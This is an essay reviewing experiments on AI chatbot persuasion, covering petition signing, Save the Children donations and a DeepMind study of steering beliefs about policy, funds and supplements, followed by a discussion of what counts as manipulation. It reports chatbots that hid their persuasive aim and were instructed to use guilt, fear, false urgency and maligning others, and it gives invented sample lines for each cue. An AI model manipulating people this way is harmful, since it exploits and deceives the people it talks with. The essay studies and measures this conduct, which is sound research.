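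But saying "I learned a lot" may be a poor measure of learning. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their partner's use of seven tactics. The AI was rated higher than human fundraisers on all seven, although it had been told to use only one. The researchers suggest that such ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. In the same way, people who had just become more favourable to a petition might say that they had learned a lot, which would inflate the correlation between reported learning and attitudes.

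The March study provides a stronger test. It doesn't depend on such reports, and the researchers assigned the strategies at random and planned the comparison in advance. The two information strategies changed attitudes more than the others did, but had no such advantage in getting people to sign. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also got the largest changes in opinion from a prompt to provide information, but the March results indicate that this finding doesn't carry over to signing a petition. The March replication matters because in September the researchers had looked for these patterns only after planning their main analysis.

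All these comparisons measure differences between conditions. Every strategy in March raised signing by at least 16 points, and a correlation across strategies can't explain that shared increase. If every chatbot convinced a similar number of people that signing was worthwhile, and each strategy then added or removed a few signatures, the correlation could be zero even though persuasion had produced most of the signatures.

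A correlation across conditions also doesn't describe individuals. Within every condition, the people whose ratings rose might have been the most likely to sign. Testing this would require comparing individuals with the same starting ratings, though those who were easily swayed might still differ from the rest in other ways.

### Supporters and everyone else

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also compared people who already supported the petition with people who didn't. Opinions changed mostly among non-supporters, while signing increased mostly among existing supporters. The researchers take this as a further sign that attitudes and behaviour change through different mechanisms in different people.

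The September study counted people as supporters only if their first rating was above 5 out of 7. The other group therefore included not only opponents and undecided people but also those who were already mildly in favour, having answered 5, one step above the midpoint. The March analysis avoided the cut-off by treating prior support as a continuous scale.

The threshold model showed that a single mechanism could produce this contrast. The contrast also fits the idea that the chatbots mobilised people. A Woodland Trust supporter who had never seen its petition may have needed little more than to hear about it.

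Campaigners can mobilise people without making action easier, by telling them that their help is needed, making the issue feel urgent, or just asking.

### How much the strategies differed

The all-combined strategy was the most successful, and issue information the least.

| Strategy | Increase in signing over control |
|---|---|
| All combined | 23.7 pp |
| If-then plans | 21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | 20.6 pp |
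| Issue information | 16.2 pp |

The overall effect was 19.7 points, so the four strategies missing from the table must have averaged about 19.

It is tempting to read a lot into the position of if-then plans near the top, because planning is the strategy that most resembles practical help. But the experiment was too small to rank most of the strategies reliably. For two groups of n people each, of whom a share p sign, the smallest true gap that an experiment will detect 80% of the time is roughly

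gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / n).

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of meeting it. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.4, the gap is 6.1 percentage points. Adjusting for people's earlier ratings, as the researchers did, would reduce it somewhat.

If-then plans beat commitment escalation by 0.6 points and trailed the all-combined strategy by 2.5. The researchers would have needed about 6,000 people per strategy to detect a 2.5-point gap reliably. If-then plans also did only about 1.7 points better than the average of the other seven strategies, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

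The 7.5-point gap between the best and worst strategies is more convincing. If all eight had been equally effective, chance would have produced an average gap of about 4.4 points, and a gap above 6.6 points about one time in twenty. So some of the differences were probably real. The plans' 5.0-point lead over issue information is harder to judge. Its interval is about 0.7 to 9.3 points when this comparison is considered alone, but eight strategies allow 28 such comparisons, and a few will look large by chance.

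The all-combined strategy may have done better because the chatbot could choose among the seven tactics as the conversation went on and drop any that was failing. Its success therefore does not show that the tactics' effects add together. If they did, the total would have been well over 100 points.

### Did the chatbots make signing easier?

The petition experiments could hardly have tested whether AI persuaders work by making action easier, since everyone had to fill in the same form and no chatbot did it for them. The size of the September bonus varied, but that changed how much people could donate and didn't affect how long it took to sign. Differences in actual effort therefore can't explain any of the 19.7 points.

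A chatbot might increase signatures by making people expect signing to take less effort. Promising that "it only takes a minute" could encourage someone who dreads long forms. Participants in the control group had no such reassurance, but once the form opened they could see that it asked only for a name and an email address, so a chatbot could do little to make it look easier. The researchers compared strategies by their effect on ratings and signatures, and none of the strategies was about effort, so the results don't show whether people's expectations changed.

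The planning chats raised signing by 21.2 points over the control group, but their lead over the other strategies was unremarkable. If-then plans were of little use here, because the form opened straight after the chat. If the plans themselves contributed little, these chats must have worked mainly through something they shared with the others. Discussing when and how someone will sign assumes that they will, and it may also lead them to make a small promise. The discussion also almost inevitably includes what the petition is for.

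The strongest evidence against the idea that AI persuaders work by making action easier comes from the chatbots that concentrated on information about the issue. Facts about child poverty or tree felling don't make a petition easier to sign, but these chatbots still achieved 82% of the average effect and 68% of the effect of the best strategy. Most of the increase in signing therefore doesn't require help with planning, pressure to make a pledge or appeals to regret.

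The 16.2-point effect of issue information is the combined effect of information, a request to sign and several minutes of attention to the cause. The fact-giving chatbots were instructed, like the rest, to get the participant to sign. Presumably most of them asked for a signature at some point, and all of them kept the conversation on the petition's subject. The effect of information alone can't be isolated, because no group had a chat in which an AI only laid out the facts or a neutral chat that ended with a plain request to sign.

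### Asking, pressure and attention

People often sign petitions because someone asks them to. Both groups saw the petition form, which was itself a request, but only the persuasive chatbots brought up the petition in conversation and argued for signing it. A supporter who would have closed an unexpected pop-up might sign if a friendly conversation led up to the request. That would raise signing mostly among people who already agreed, leave ratings almost unchanged and produce similar results for every strategy, all of which fits what the researchers found.

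Social pressure could have the same effect. A participant who has just told a chatbot that she cares about animals may feel awkward about refusing to sign a petition to help them. The commitment escalation strategy builds this pressure deliberately, but it did only about one point better than the average strategy. Either the pressure adds little, or participants already felt plenty of it in the other chats.

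Participants may also have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. They were being paid, the form appeared inside the study, and an AI had just spent several minutes recommending the petition. This is less of a concern with a real signature than with a rating, because signing requires giving a name and an email address, but it can't be ruled out. The effect was concentrated among supporters, which suggests that people did not sign just anything to be obliging. However, mild pressure would also mainly affect people who were already close to signing.

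The chatbots were instructed to hide their purpose, which might have weakened people's defences. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, even for a chatbot with 95.7% of its claims scoring above the study's accuracy threshold. No group in the petition experiments was told the chatbot's aim, so the results don't show how much disclosure would have reduced signing. The reduction would perhaps have been small, since a chatbot that asks for a signature has more or less revealed its aim.

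Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI, which may also have affected the petition results. Some participants in pilot studies said this was because an AI can't really hold an opinion, or because its position is fixed in advance. If petition participants felt the same, they may not have challenged the chatbot's case for signing. But people who argue back less should also change their opinions more, so this doesn't explain why signing rose so much while ratings barely changed.

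Attention is perhaps the most important rival explanation, because it follows directly from the choice of control group. The neutral chat also took up time and involved an AI, but when the form opened, one group had been thinking about child poverty for several minutes and the other about fluoride. Part of the 19.7 points could come from the topic being fresh in people's minds, regardless of what the chatbot said.

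A different control group would remove some of this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies of AI influence with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Control participants turned over information cards on the same topic that others discussed with an AI, and the cards favoured one side, as the AI did. Any extra effect of the AI must therefore come from something beyond spending time on the topic and reading one-sided information about it. If Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had used such cards, the effect they found on signing would probably have been smaller, and it would have been a better measure of what conversation adds. Their neutral chat instead measures how many more signatures a campaign gets when an AI talks to people about its petition than when nobody does. For that purpose,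 attention is part of the effect and there's no reason to remove it.

Outside a paid study, a campaign also can't take people's attention for granted. In a commentary, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026), who researches the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting someone's attention the difficult one. If much of the petition effect came from keeping the cause in front of people for seven minutes, a chatbot that they can close after ten seconds will get far fewer signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also say that the actions they measured were relatively easy, and that further research should look at harder ones, such as vaccination and changes in diet.

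### How much signing the change in ratings can explain

We can use the threshold model to estimate roughly how many of the extra signatures could have come from people liking the petition more. Suppose a 0.15 standard deviation rise in ratings raised everyone's V by 0.15, while effort stayed the same. The gain in signing would then depend on how many people would have signed without persuasion.

| Share signing after a neutral chat | Predicted gain from a shift of 0.15 | Shift needed for a gain of 19.7 pp |
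|---|---|---|
| 16% | 3.9 pp | 0.63 |
| 25% | 5.0 pp | 0.54 |
| 40% | 5.9 pp | 0.50 |

At any of these starting points, the change in ratings accounts for between a fifth and a third of the increase. V would have had to rise more than three times as much to produce the full increase.

This calculation assumes that V follows a bell curve, that everyone moves by the same amount, and that a shift in a person's rating of the petition means an equal shift in V. If V also depends on other things, such as whether people think petitions work, then a small change in ratings means an even smaller change in V, and the prediction of 4 to 6 points is too high. It is also too high if most of the movement was among people far from signing, as the results for supporters and non-supporters suggest.

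The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because people answer rating questions carelessly and the noise this adds makes a real change look smaller in standard deviations. If noise made up 30% of the variation in ratings, the true shift would be about 0.18 and the predicted gain about 5 to 7 points. Noise would have to make up more than 90% of the variation for the change in ratings to explain the whole observed gain, which is very unlikely for people who had just been asked about the same petition twice.

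The remaining 13 to 16 points are good evidence against the simplest belief account, but they don't have to come from a fall in c. The formula gives the same result whether c falls by about 0.4 because signing seems less trouble, or V rises by another 0.4 because people have come to believe that their signature will count or that they would regret not signing.

Attention could also explain the gap without any further change in V or c. Suppose that signing is worth the effort for 40% of the control group, but half of those people close the pop-up without considering it, so 20% sign. A persuasive chat raises V by 0.15, which increases the share for whom signing is worthwhile to 45.9%. If the chat also gets about six in seven of these people to consider the form properly, 39.7% sign. These invented numbers reproduce the full effect of 19.7 points with a small change in opinion and no change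 in the effort the form takes.

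## Donations, investments and health choices

In a contest with professional fundraisers, an AI raised donations by a large amount. If AI persuaders worked mainly by making action easier, they should do worse with donations than with petitions, which take only a minute and an email address to sign. The main cost of donating is the money itself, which a chatbot can't reduce. In a Google DeepMind study of policies, investments and health supplements, AI changed what people thought more than what they did.

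### An AI against professional fundraisers

In their last study comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of opinions. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They hired 18 of its canvassers at £140 an hour and offered cash prizes to the best performers.

The 2,888 participants chatted by text with either a canvasser or the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, except for a control group, who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive chats lasted a median of ten minutes. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children and kept the rest.

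The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0). A percentage point is a penny per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6), less than a third as much.

The canvassers had to type every message during the chat rather than paste in prepared text, so the contest may understate what they achieve in their normal work. This restriction doesn't affect the comparison between the AI and the control group.

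The AI in the fundraising contest also had a much larger effect on donations than the chatbots in the petition experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive chats in those experiments raised donations to the campaign groups by only 4.9 points of the bonus, or about 8p. But the petition chatbots were told to seek signatures, whereas the fundraising AI was told to seek donations.

### More givers and larger gifts

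The share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher after a chat with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9p higher.

Suppose that 80% of the people who talked with a canvasser donated, and that donors gave 60p on average. That makes 48p per person. With the AI, 86% would donate about 73p on average, or 63p per person, which reproduces the overall gap of 14.7p. If the AI had only brought in more donors at 60p each, the gap would have been 3.6p. The starting figures are invented, but because nobody could give more than £1, any figures that fit the reported gaps show that most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts.

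This matters because less effort should produce more donors but not larger gifts. Let V(g) be the value a person places on giving g pence, and c the effort of donating at all. The person's net benefit from giving is

V(g) − g − c.

Choosing 90p on a screen takes no more effort than choosing 10p, so c doesn't depend on g. Lowering c leads some people to give who otherwise wouldn't, but it doesn't change the best amount for those who would have given anyway. The new donors would also tend to be less keen, so lowering c alone should leave the average gift among donors the same or reduce it, but the average rose by 12.9p.

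The larger gifts are therefore good evidence that the AI made people value giving more or feel more pressure to give a lot. A persuader who suggests donating the whole pound can increase gifts without changing anyone's view of what a pound achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test an AI that avoided suggesting amounts, so the results can't separate these explanations.

### Why the ratings can't identify the cause

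The AI was instructed to use impact-efficacy information, such as what £1 pays for. This favours the explanation that it works by changing minds, because such facts can affect what people think giving achieves.

The participants' own ratings, taken alone, might suggest that the AI outperformed the canvassers by helping people plan. After the chat, participants answered 14 questions about their partner, two for each of the seven tactics from the March petition study. They rated the AI above the canvassers on every question. The gap was largest on if-then planning (15.0 points out of 100), followed by commitment escalation (12.6) and impact-efficacy information (10.3).

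The high ratings may reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

The ratings are somewhat informative, since participants in the petition experiments generally gave each strategy its highest score on the tactic it was meant to use. But the fundraising figures are differences between the AI's ratings and the canvassers' ratings, so they don't show how much each tactic affected donations. The canvassers had raised money for Save the Children for years and presumably also explained what donations pay for. That would narrow the gap on that tactic even if it was the main reason people gave. Canvassers typing short messages may also have had less time to explain how and when to donate, which would widen the gap on planning even if planning had no effect.

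People also had little need for planning in this study, since they could donate straight after the chat. The researchers gave the AI one set of instructions throughout, so they couldn't tell whether planning contributed. To find out, they would have had to assign some participants to an AI that used plans and others to one that didn't.

Reading the transcripts doesn't solve the problem either. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) used language models to label every persuasive message in 1,017 online conversations in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. The labels covered 41 strategies in 11 categories. The categories a persuader used explained very little about who donated (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means they explain nothing).

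Some individual strategies were correlated with giving or refusing. People donated in 33% of the conversations that contained an appeal to guilt and in 56% of the others, but persuaders may turn to guilt when someone is already refusing. Similarly, appeals to commitment were correlated with more giving, but the correlation was no longer significant once Petrova and colleagues accounted for how positive and interested the listener sounded. A persuader is more likely to ask for a commitment from someone who seems willing.

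An earlier analysis of part of the same collection tested ten strategies and found only one, "donation information", significantly linked to giving. If that label mostly means practical details about how to donate, the result weakly supports the view that persuaders work by making action easier. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% standard have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, and the analysis did not correct for this.

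### Donations where help could hardly matter

The experiment in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (White, Allen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of argument. Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate among the world's most effective charities. Some then talked with an AI that argued for the malaria charity, some read a fixed AI-written message, and the rest had a control conversation.

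According to a later preprint, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, the conversation raised donations to the malaria charity by 45.9% compared with the control, and the fixed message raised them by 28.7%. The conversation also changed people's moral attitudes.

The whole dollar went to charity in every case, so participants gave up nothing by changing their minds, and dividing the money differently took no extra effort. Practical help therefore can't plausibly explain the result. The fixed message, which couldn't answer questions or guide anyone, still had 63% of the conversation's effect. This is strong evidence that AI can change where money goes by changing what people think, but weaker evidence about getting people to give their own money, since dividing someone else's dollar is not very different from rating two charities.

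A short text can make some difference to how much people donate. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), 658 people in one experiment and 642 in another saw six posts in the style of social media, each asking for donations to a different charity. Participants could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. Posts by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than posts by behavioural science students or by members of the public who had a financial incentive to write well.

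Readers used the same donation screen whoever had written the post, so the AI's small lead can't have come from making it easier to donate. Posts in the first experiment were also limited to 280 characters, which left little room for the long lists of facts that seem to give chatbots their advantage in changing opinions. But everyone saw posts from both sources, and without a comparison group that saw no posts, the experiments don't show how much either kind increased giving overall.

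### A second chance to give

About four and a half months after the fundraising contest, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back, gave them another £1 bonus and again let them donate to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The estimated difference between the two groups was 1.4p (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0).

The lack of a detected effect on later donations is weak evidence that the first donations came from pressure or a passing mood rather than a lasting belief that small donations do a lot of good. The AI's effects on opinion in the same contest also shrank, to about 15% of their original size after five to ten months. If the effect on donations shrank equally, about 3p would have remained. The follow-up could easily have missed an effect that small, because the original estimate had a margin of error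 of almost 5p and the follow-up estimate was probably no more precise.

The result shows that one conversation doesn't make people markedly more generous donors for months, but not whether the original change was in their beliefs.

### Policies, funds and supplements

Google DeepMind's study measured the same people's beliefs and actions on three topics. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each person gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, gave a final opinion and had two opportunities to act on it.

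About a third of the participants read information cards. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds. Under *explicit steering*, the AI had instructions to win people over with manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear. Under *non-explicit steering*, it had the same goal but was not told to use those tactics and was not allowed to deceive people.

In the policy studies, the AI argued for or against a proposal such as ending a tax break for private schools. Participants could then say they wanted to sign an anonymous petition, and could donate part of a bonus of £3, $3 or ₹180 to a campaign group.

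In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and the AI argued for one of the funds. Participants could then ask to speak to a financial adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen mix. The bonus was £1 in the UK and $1 in the US, which they believed could double, stay the same or fall by half.

In the health studies, participants chose between a stronger supplement and one with fewer risks, for sleep, digestion or inflammation. They could ask to consult a health adviser, and could give up at least a fifth of their bonus for a short trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

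### Beliefs moved more than actions

Akbulut and colleagues report two measures of belief change. They counted a belief as *flipped* if someone moved from the opposite side to the side the AI or the cards favoured. They counted it as *strengthened* if someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

The results are odds ratios, with the cards as the control. In finance, 35% of people who could flip did so after reading the cards, which gives odds of 35 to 65, or 0.54. After the AI's explicit steering, 65% flipped, which gives odds of 1.87. The odds ratio is 1.87 divided by 0.54, or about 3.4, although the share of people who flipped did not quite double.

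The table gives the results for explicit steering, all three countries combined. The percentages come from the published counts of participants. An interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no effect.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy | Belief flipped | 31% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
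| Policy | Signed petition | 34% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance | Belief flipped | 35% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance | Asked for adviser | 17% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance | Staked bonus | 52% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
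| Health | Belief flipped | 46% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health | Paid for trial | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

In policy and finance, both belief measures moved more than either action. In health, more people flipped their opinion, but neither action clearly changed. If AI worked only by making action easier, we would instead expect more people to act while their opinions stayed roughly the same.

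The gap between changes in belief and changes in behaviour is widest in finance. On the d scale used earlier for field trials, the effect is 0.77 for flipping, which measures belief, 0.26 for staking the bonus and 0.10 for asking for an adviser. Staking the bonus therefore changed about a third as much as belief, and asking for an adviser about an eighth as much. In the experiments on intentions, behaviour changed about half as much as belief.

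Part of the reason may be that the beliefs and the acts didn't match closely. Staking a bonus on a fund depends on expecting the fund to grow, which is close to what the AI argued. Asking for an adviser doesn't follow from preferring one fund to another, and someone the AI has thoroughly convinced may even feel less need for a second opinion. Ajzen's theory would predict this ordering.

Participants in the health study also found the AI less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than participants in the other studies did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety rules on medical topics may have made it a duller conversation partner. Under non-explicit steering, it strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did (an odds ratio of 0.73). Because the AI barely changed beliefs, the health study provides little evidence about whether belief change leads to action.

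Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK or the US to act on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons combine people who talked with the AI and people who read cards, so they reflect general differences in willingness to act or in what the bonus was worth, not in how the AI worked.

### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing the AI with one-sided cards instead of a neutral chat makes its effects look smaller, and more so when the cards are more persuasive. The health cards, written as reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive, strengthening 58% of preferences compared with 17% in finance.

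Signing rose by 6.7 percentage points here, compared with 19.7 in the larger petition experiment, where the control group had a neutral chat. The choice of control could explain some of that difference, but the studies also differed in their models, instructions, petitions and countries.

A more serious problem is that Akbulut and colleagues always offered people a petition that matched their *final* opinion. Someone who still opposed a policy after the AI had argued for it saw a petition against it. The researchers counted only signatures on the side the AI had argued for, so these people could not count as signers even if they signed.

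Changing someone's mind therefore also changed which petition they saw. If nobody who started on the favoured side left it, about 77% of participants ended up there after talking with the AI, compared with 69% after reading the cards. If people on that side were also equally likely to sign in both groups, the additional converts alone would raise signing by about 4 of the 6.7 points. This is a direct route from belief to action, but the study's design created it by making the petition depend on people's views. The study doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had seen the same petition, as they did in the experiments with real petitions.

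The finance and health measures have the opposite weakness. They record whether people acted on their final choice, but not whether the AI changed that choice. Imagine 100 people who prefer the risky fund, 52 of whom would stake their bonus on it. An AI convinces all 100 to prefer the safe fund, and 52 stake their bonus on that instead. All the staked money is now on a different fund, but the odds ratio for staking is exactly 1. The small effects on action in finance and health may therefore hide large changes in what people chose.

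The DeepMind results count against the idea that AI persuaders work only by making action easier, because people's beliefs plainly changed. They are much weaker evidence that the changed beliefs had little influence on behaviour.

### Easy acts and hard ones

Participants in these studies had to do quite different things. The effects in the table are percentage-point differences in the share of people who acted, except for the Save the Children donation, where they are differences in the share of the bonus donated. The DeepMind figures are again for explicit steering.

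| Act | What it demanded | What the AI had to achieve | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real petition, March study | A form, a real name and an email address | A signature | 19.7 |
| Donation to Save the Children | Up to £1 | A donation | 21.3 |
| DeepMind petition | Agreeing to sign anonymously | A change of opinion | 6.7 |
| DeepMind donation | Part of a £3 bonus or equivalent | A change of opinion | 2.6 |
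| Staking a bonus | Risking part of a small bonus | A change of investment | 10.3 |
| Financial adviser | Time for a later conversation | A change of investment | 2.7 |
| Supplement trial | At least a fifth of the bonus | A change of preference | 1.3 |

Persuasion didn't have larger effects on easier acts. Agreeing to an anonymous petition takes less effort than filling in a real form and doesn't bring campaign emails, but persuasion had a smaller effect on it. The same pattern appeared within a single experiment, the March petition study, where participants could also direct 25p of the researchers' money to the campaign group at no cost to themselves. Persuasive chats increased the share who did so by only 6.1 points, less than a third of the effect on signing.

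The effects were largest where the AI was trying to get people to take the action being measured. This would explain why people in the petition experiments acted more than their change in opinion seemed to justify, whereas in the DeepMind study opinions moved more than actions. A chatbot told to get a signature can spend the whole conversation on why that signature matters and ask for it directly, while one told to change an opinion has no particular reason to mention a petition that comes up later. The different control groups also contribute to the contrast, so the table can't show how much the instructions mattered.

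None of the AI systems could do any part of these acts for people, and most of the acts needed little practical help. AppcoUK's donors gave an average of about £36.50 each, far more than the £1 at stake in the contest. A regular donation also requires bank details and a decision about next month's budget. An assistant that filled in the form would save a donor some trouble, but it would still have to convince them the money was worth giving.

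## When practical help counts as manipulation

When an assistant fills in a donation form for someone, the completed form may be the reason that person gives. Few people would call this manipulative, because the assistant doesn't lie to anyone or make them feel guilty. Most accounts of manipulation start from lies, guilt trips and hidden messages, and they are unclear or conflict on whether this kind of help counts.

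### Reasons, and ways around them

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation, which gets around a person's reasoning, with rational persuasion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as offering reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. For example, when a chatbot argues that a party can win most of the seats with well under half of the votes, the listener can check the claim, or accept it and decide that it doesn't matter.

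Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Sunstein calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. But in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle points out that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that someone who openly guilt-trips another person is trying to manipulate them but failing to hide it.

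Other accounts define manipulation as trickery, which leads a person into a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, or as pressure, which makes refusing unpleasant but not impossible. Noggle's own account combines the two by defining manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be adopting a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, or acting against her better judgement, which philosophers call an *akratic* choice.

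In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms. *Process harm* is the attempt to undermine a person's ability to decide for herself, and they think every manipulation involves it, even one that fails. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for her. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) similarly objects that manipulation disrespects people's autonomy and displaces their choices about their own lives.

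A person can be harmed by being manipulated or by being left worse off, and either can happen without the other. A guilt trip can get someone to have a vaccination she needs, and an honest argument can persuade her to invest in a fund that loses money.

### Why practical help fits badly

Suppose a chatbot writes to a supporter of electoral reform: "Here's the petition. It asks for your name and email address. You said you'd be home at six, so I'll remind you then." Every statement is true, and nothing in the message plays on her emotions. But it gives her hardly any reason to sign, so it isn't much of a rational argument either. Messages like this could still bring in as many signatures as a good argument, by saving people effort and helping them remember.

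Noggle quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation corrupts the way she decides between them. Practical help changes the options too, by making one of them easier, so it is more like offering a discount than lying. Someone who signs because the form is now short is responding to a real change in how much work signing takes.

Plans are harder to classify. As the coupon experiments showed, an if-then plan works partly by getting people to act with less deliberation when the moment comes. Even if manipulation means bypassing deliberation, such a plan isn't necessarily manipulative, because a person who makes a plan has deliberated in advance. But a chatbot can also write a plan for someone who has barely thought about whether she wants to act.

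### What a count of manipulative cues leaves out

To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues counted instances of eight manipulative cues. They chose the cues from an earlier paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), after asking experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics which mattered most. The examples in the table are invented.

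| Cue | What it might look like in a chat about a petition |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "After all they've suffered, you'd just walk away?" |
| Appeal to fear | "If this fails, your family could be next." |
| Othering and maligning | "Only people who hate this country oppose it." |
| Inducing doubt in one's environment | "Nobody around you is telling you the truth about this." |
| Inducing doubt in one's perception | "You can't have read that. You must be confused." |
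| False promises | "Sign, and the law will change by Friday." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone else your age has signed." |
| False urgency or scarcity | "You have ten minutes left," when there is no deadline |

The list doesn't include supplying a plan, a link or a completed form, so an AI that handled only logistics could score zero however much it changed what people did. The omission is at least partly deliberate, because Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *nudging*, or changing the setting in which people choose, from manipulation. The distinction is defensible, but it means that a low count doesn't show that an AI has little influence over behaviour.

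The list of cues also leaves out hiding one's aim, although Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals. The AI had a covert goal under both explicit and non-explicit steering, so a conversation with none of the listed cues could still fall short of their standard for rational persuasion.

A language model searched for the cues in every AI response from the policy studies, and the researchers assessed its accuracy on 499 responses that people had also labelled. The model found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering, where the AI had instructions to use such tactics, and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning others.

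These are shares of responses, and each conversation had at least five. If cues occurred at random, the share of five-response conversations with at least one cue would be

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ = 37%

under non-explicit steering, and 84% under explicit steering. In practice, cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both shares lower.

More cues did not reliably increase influence. In the policy studies, explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses with cues but made no significant difference to beliefs or actions. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs in finance and flipped more in health, but Akbulut and colleagues did not report cue counts for those two topics.

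People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the AI wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it cast doubt on their environment or maligned other people. As with appeals to guilt in the Save the Children conversations, these correlations don't show what effect the cues had. The researchers also didn't correct for testing many cues and outcomes at once.

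The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more reliable because it is randomised. But an AI that appeals less to guilt may present more facts instead, so similar results don't show that the cues themselves had no effect.

### Whose wish the help serves

One defence of practical help is that it often lets people carry out a decision they have already made. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away arguably supports her choice, though it would be better to help her plan the evening or drive her to her sister's.

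Making things harder can also be wrong. According to Noggle, Sunstein uses the word *sludge* for obstacles meant to put people off. If a company wrongs its customers by making them post a letter to cancel a subscription, an assistant that writes and sends the letter helps them.

But people have more wishes than they have time for, and whoever provides the help chooses which ones to make easy. Suppose everyone has time to sign one of two petitions, A or B. People value the two equally on average, and the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If both forms take the same effort, half of the people sign each. If an assistant cuts the effort of signing A by 0.6, the share who sign A becomes

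P(V_A − V_B > −0.6) = Φ(0.6 / √2) = 66%.

About one person in six now signs A instead of B, although nobody has heard an argument for either. None of these people has made a mistake, since A's much shorter form makes it the better choice for them. Examining only each person's decision would therefore reveal nothing wrong. But whoever controls the assistant has moved 16% of the signatures from one cause to another, and most of the signers may not know that anyone chose to do this. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studying individual conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups and societies.

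Some favouritism is unavoidable because an assistant can't make everything equally easy, but Noggle explains why this doesn't excuse deliberate favouritism. A man in a packed subway car can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to deliberately bump a rival for a job off the train.

Help can also come too quickly. People may reconsider while they fill in a form. An assistant that fills it in for them helps those who would have forgotten to do it, but it also gives people who would have changed their minds less time to do so.

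### A voter, a supporter and a buyer

A man asks a chatbot to help him vote on Thursday. It asks when he finishes work, looks up his polling station and tells him which documents to bring. He chose the goal, knows what the plan is for and can ignore it. The plan may lead him to act with less thought on the day, but that is the help he asked for. None of the definitions gives a good reason to call this manipulation.

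It would be more troubling if the chatbot gave careful plans to people it predicted would vote for one party and vague plans to everyone else. The man would still have no complaint about the help he received, but the people given vague plans and the other parties would.

The second case is closer to the petition experiments. A woman who supports electoral reform chats with an AI that has been told to get her signature and hide that purpose. It gives her accurate facts, mentions that the form is short and sends her the link. She agrees with the petition and knows what signing means, so the AI is helping her act on a view she already holds. But she doesn't know that it would have recommended signing no matter what she said, and she may mistake its recommendation for impartial advice.

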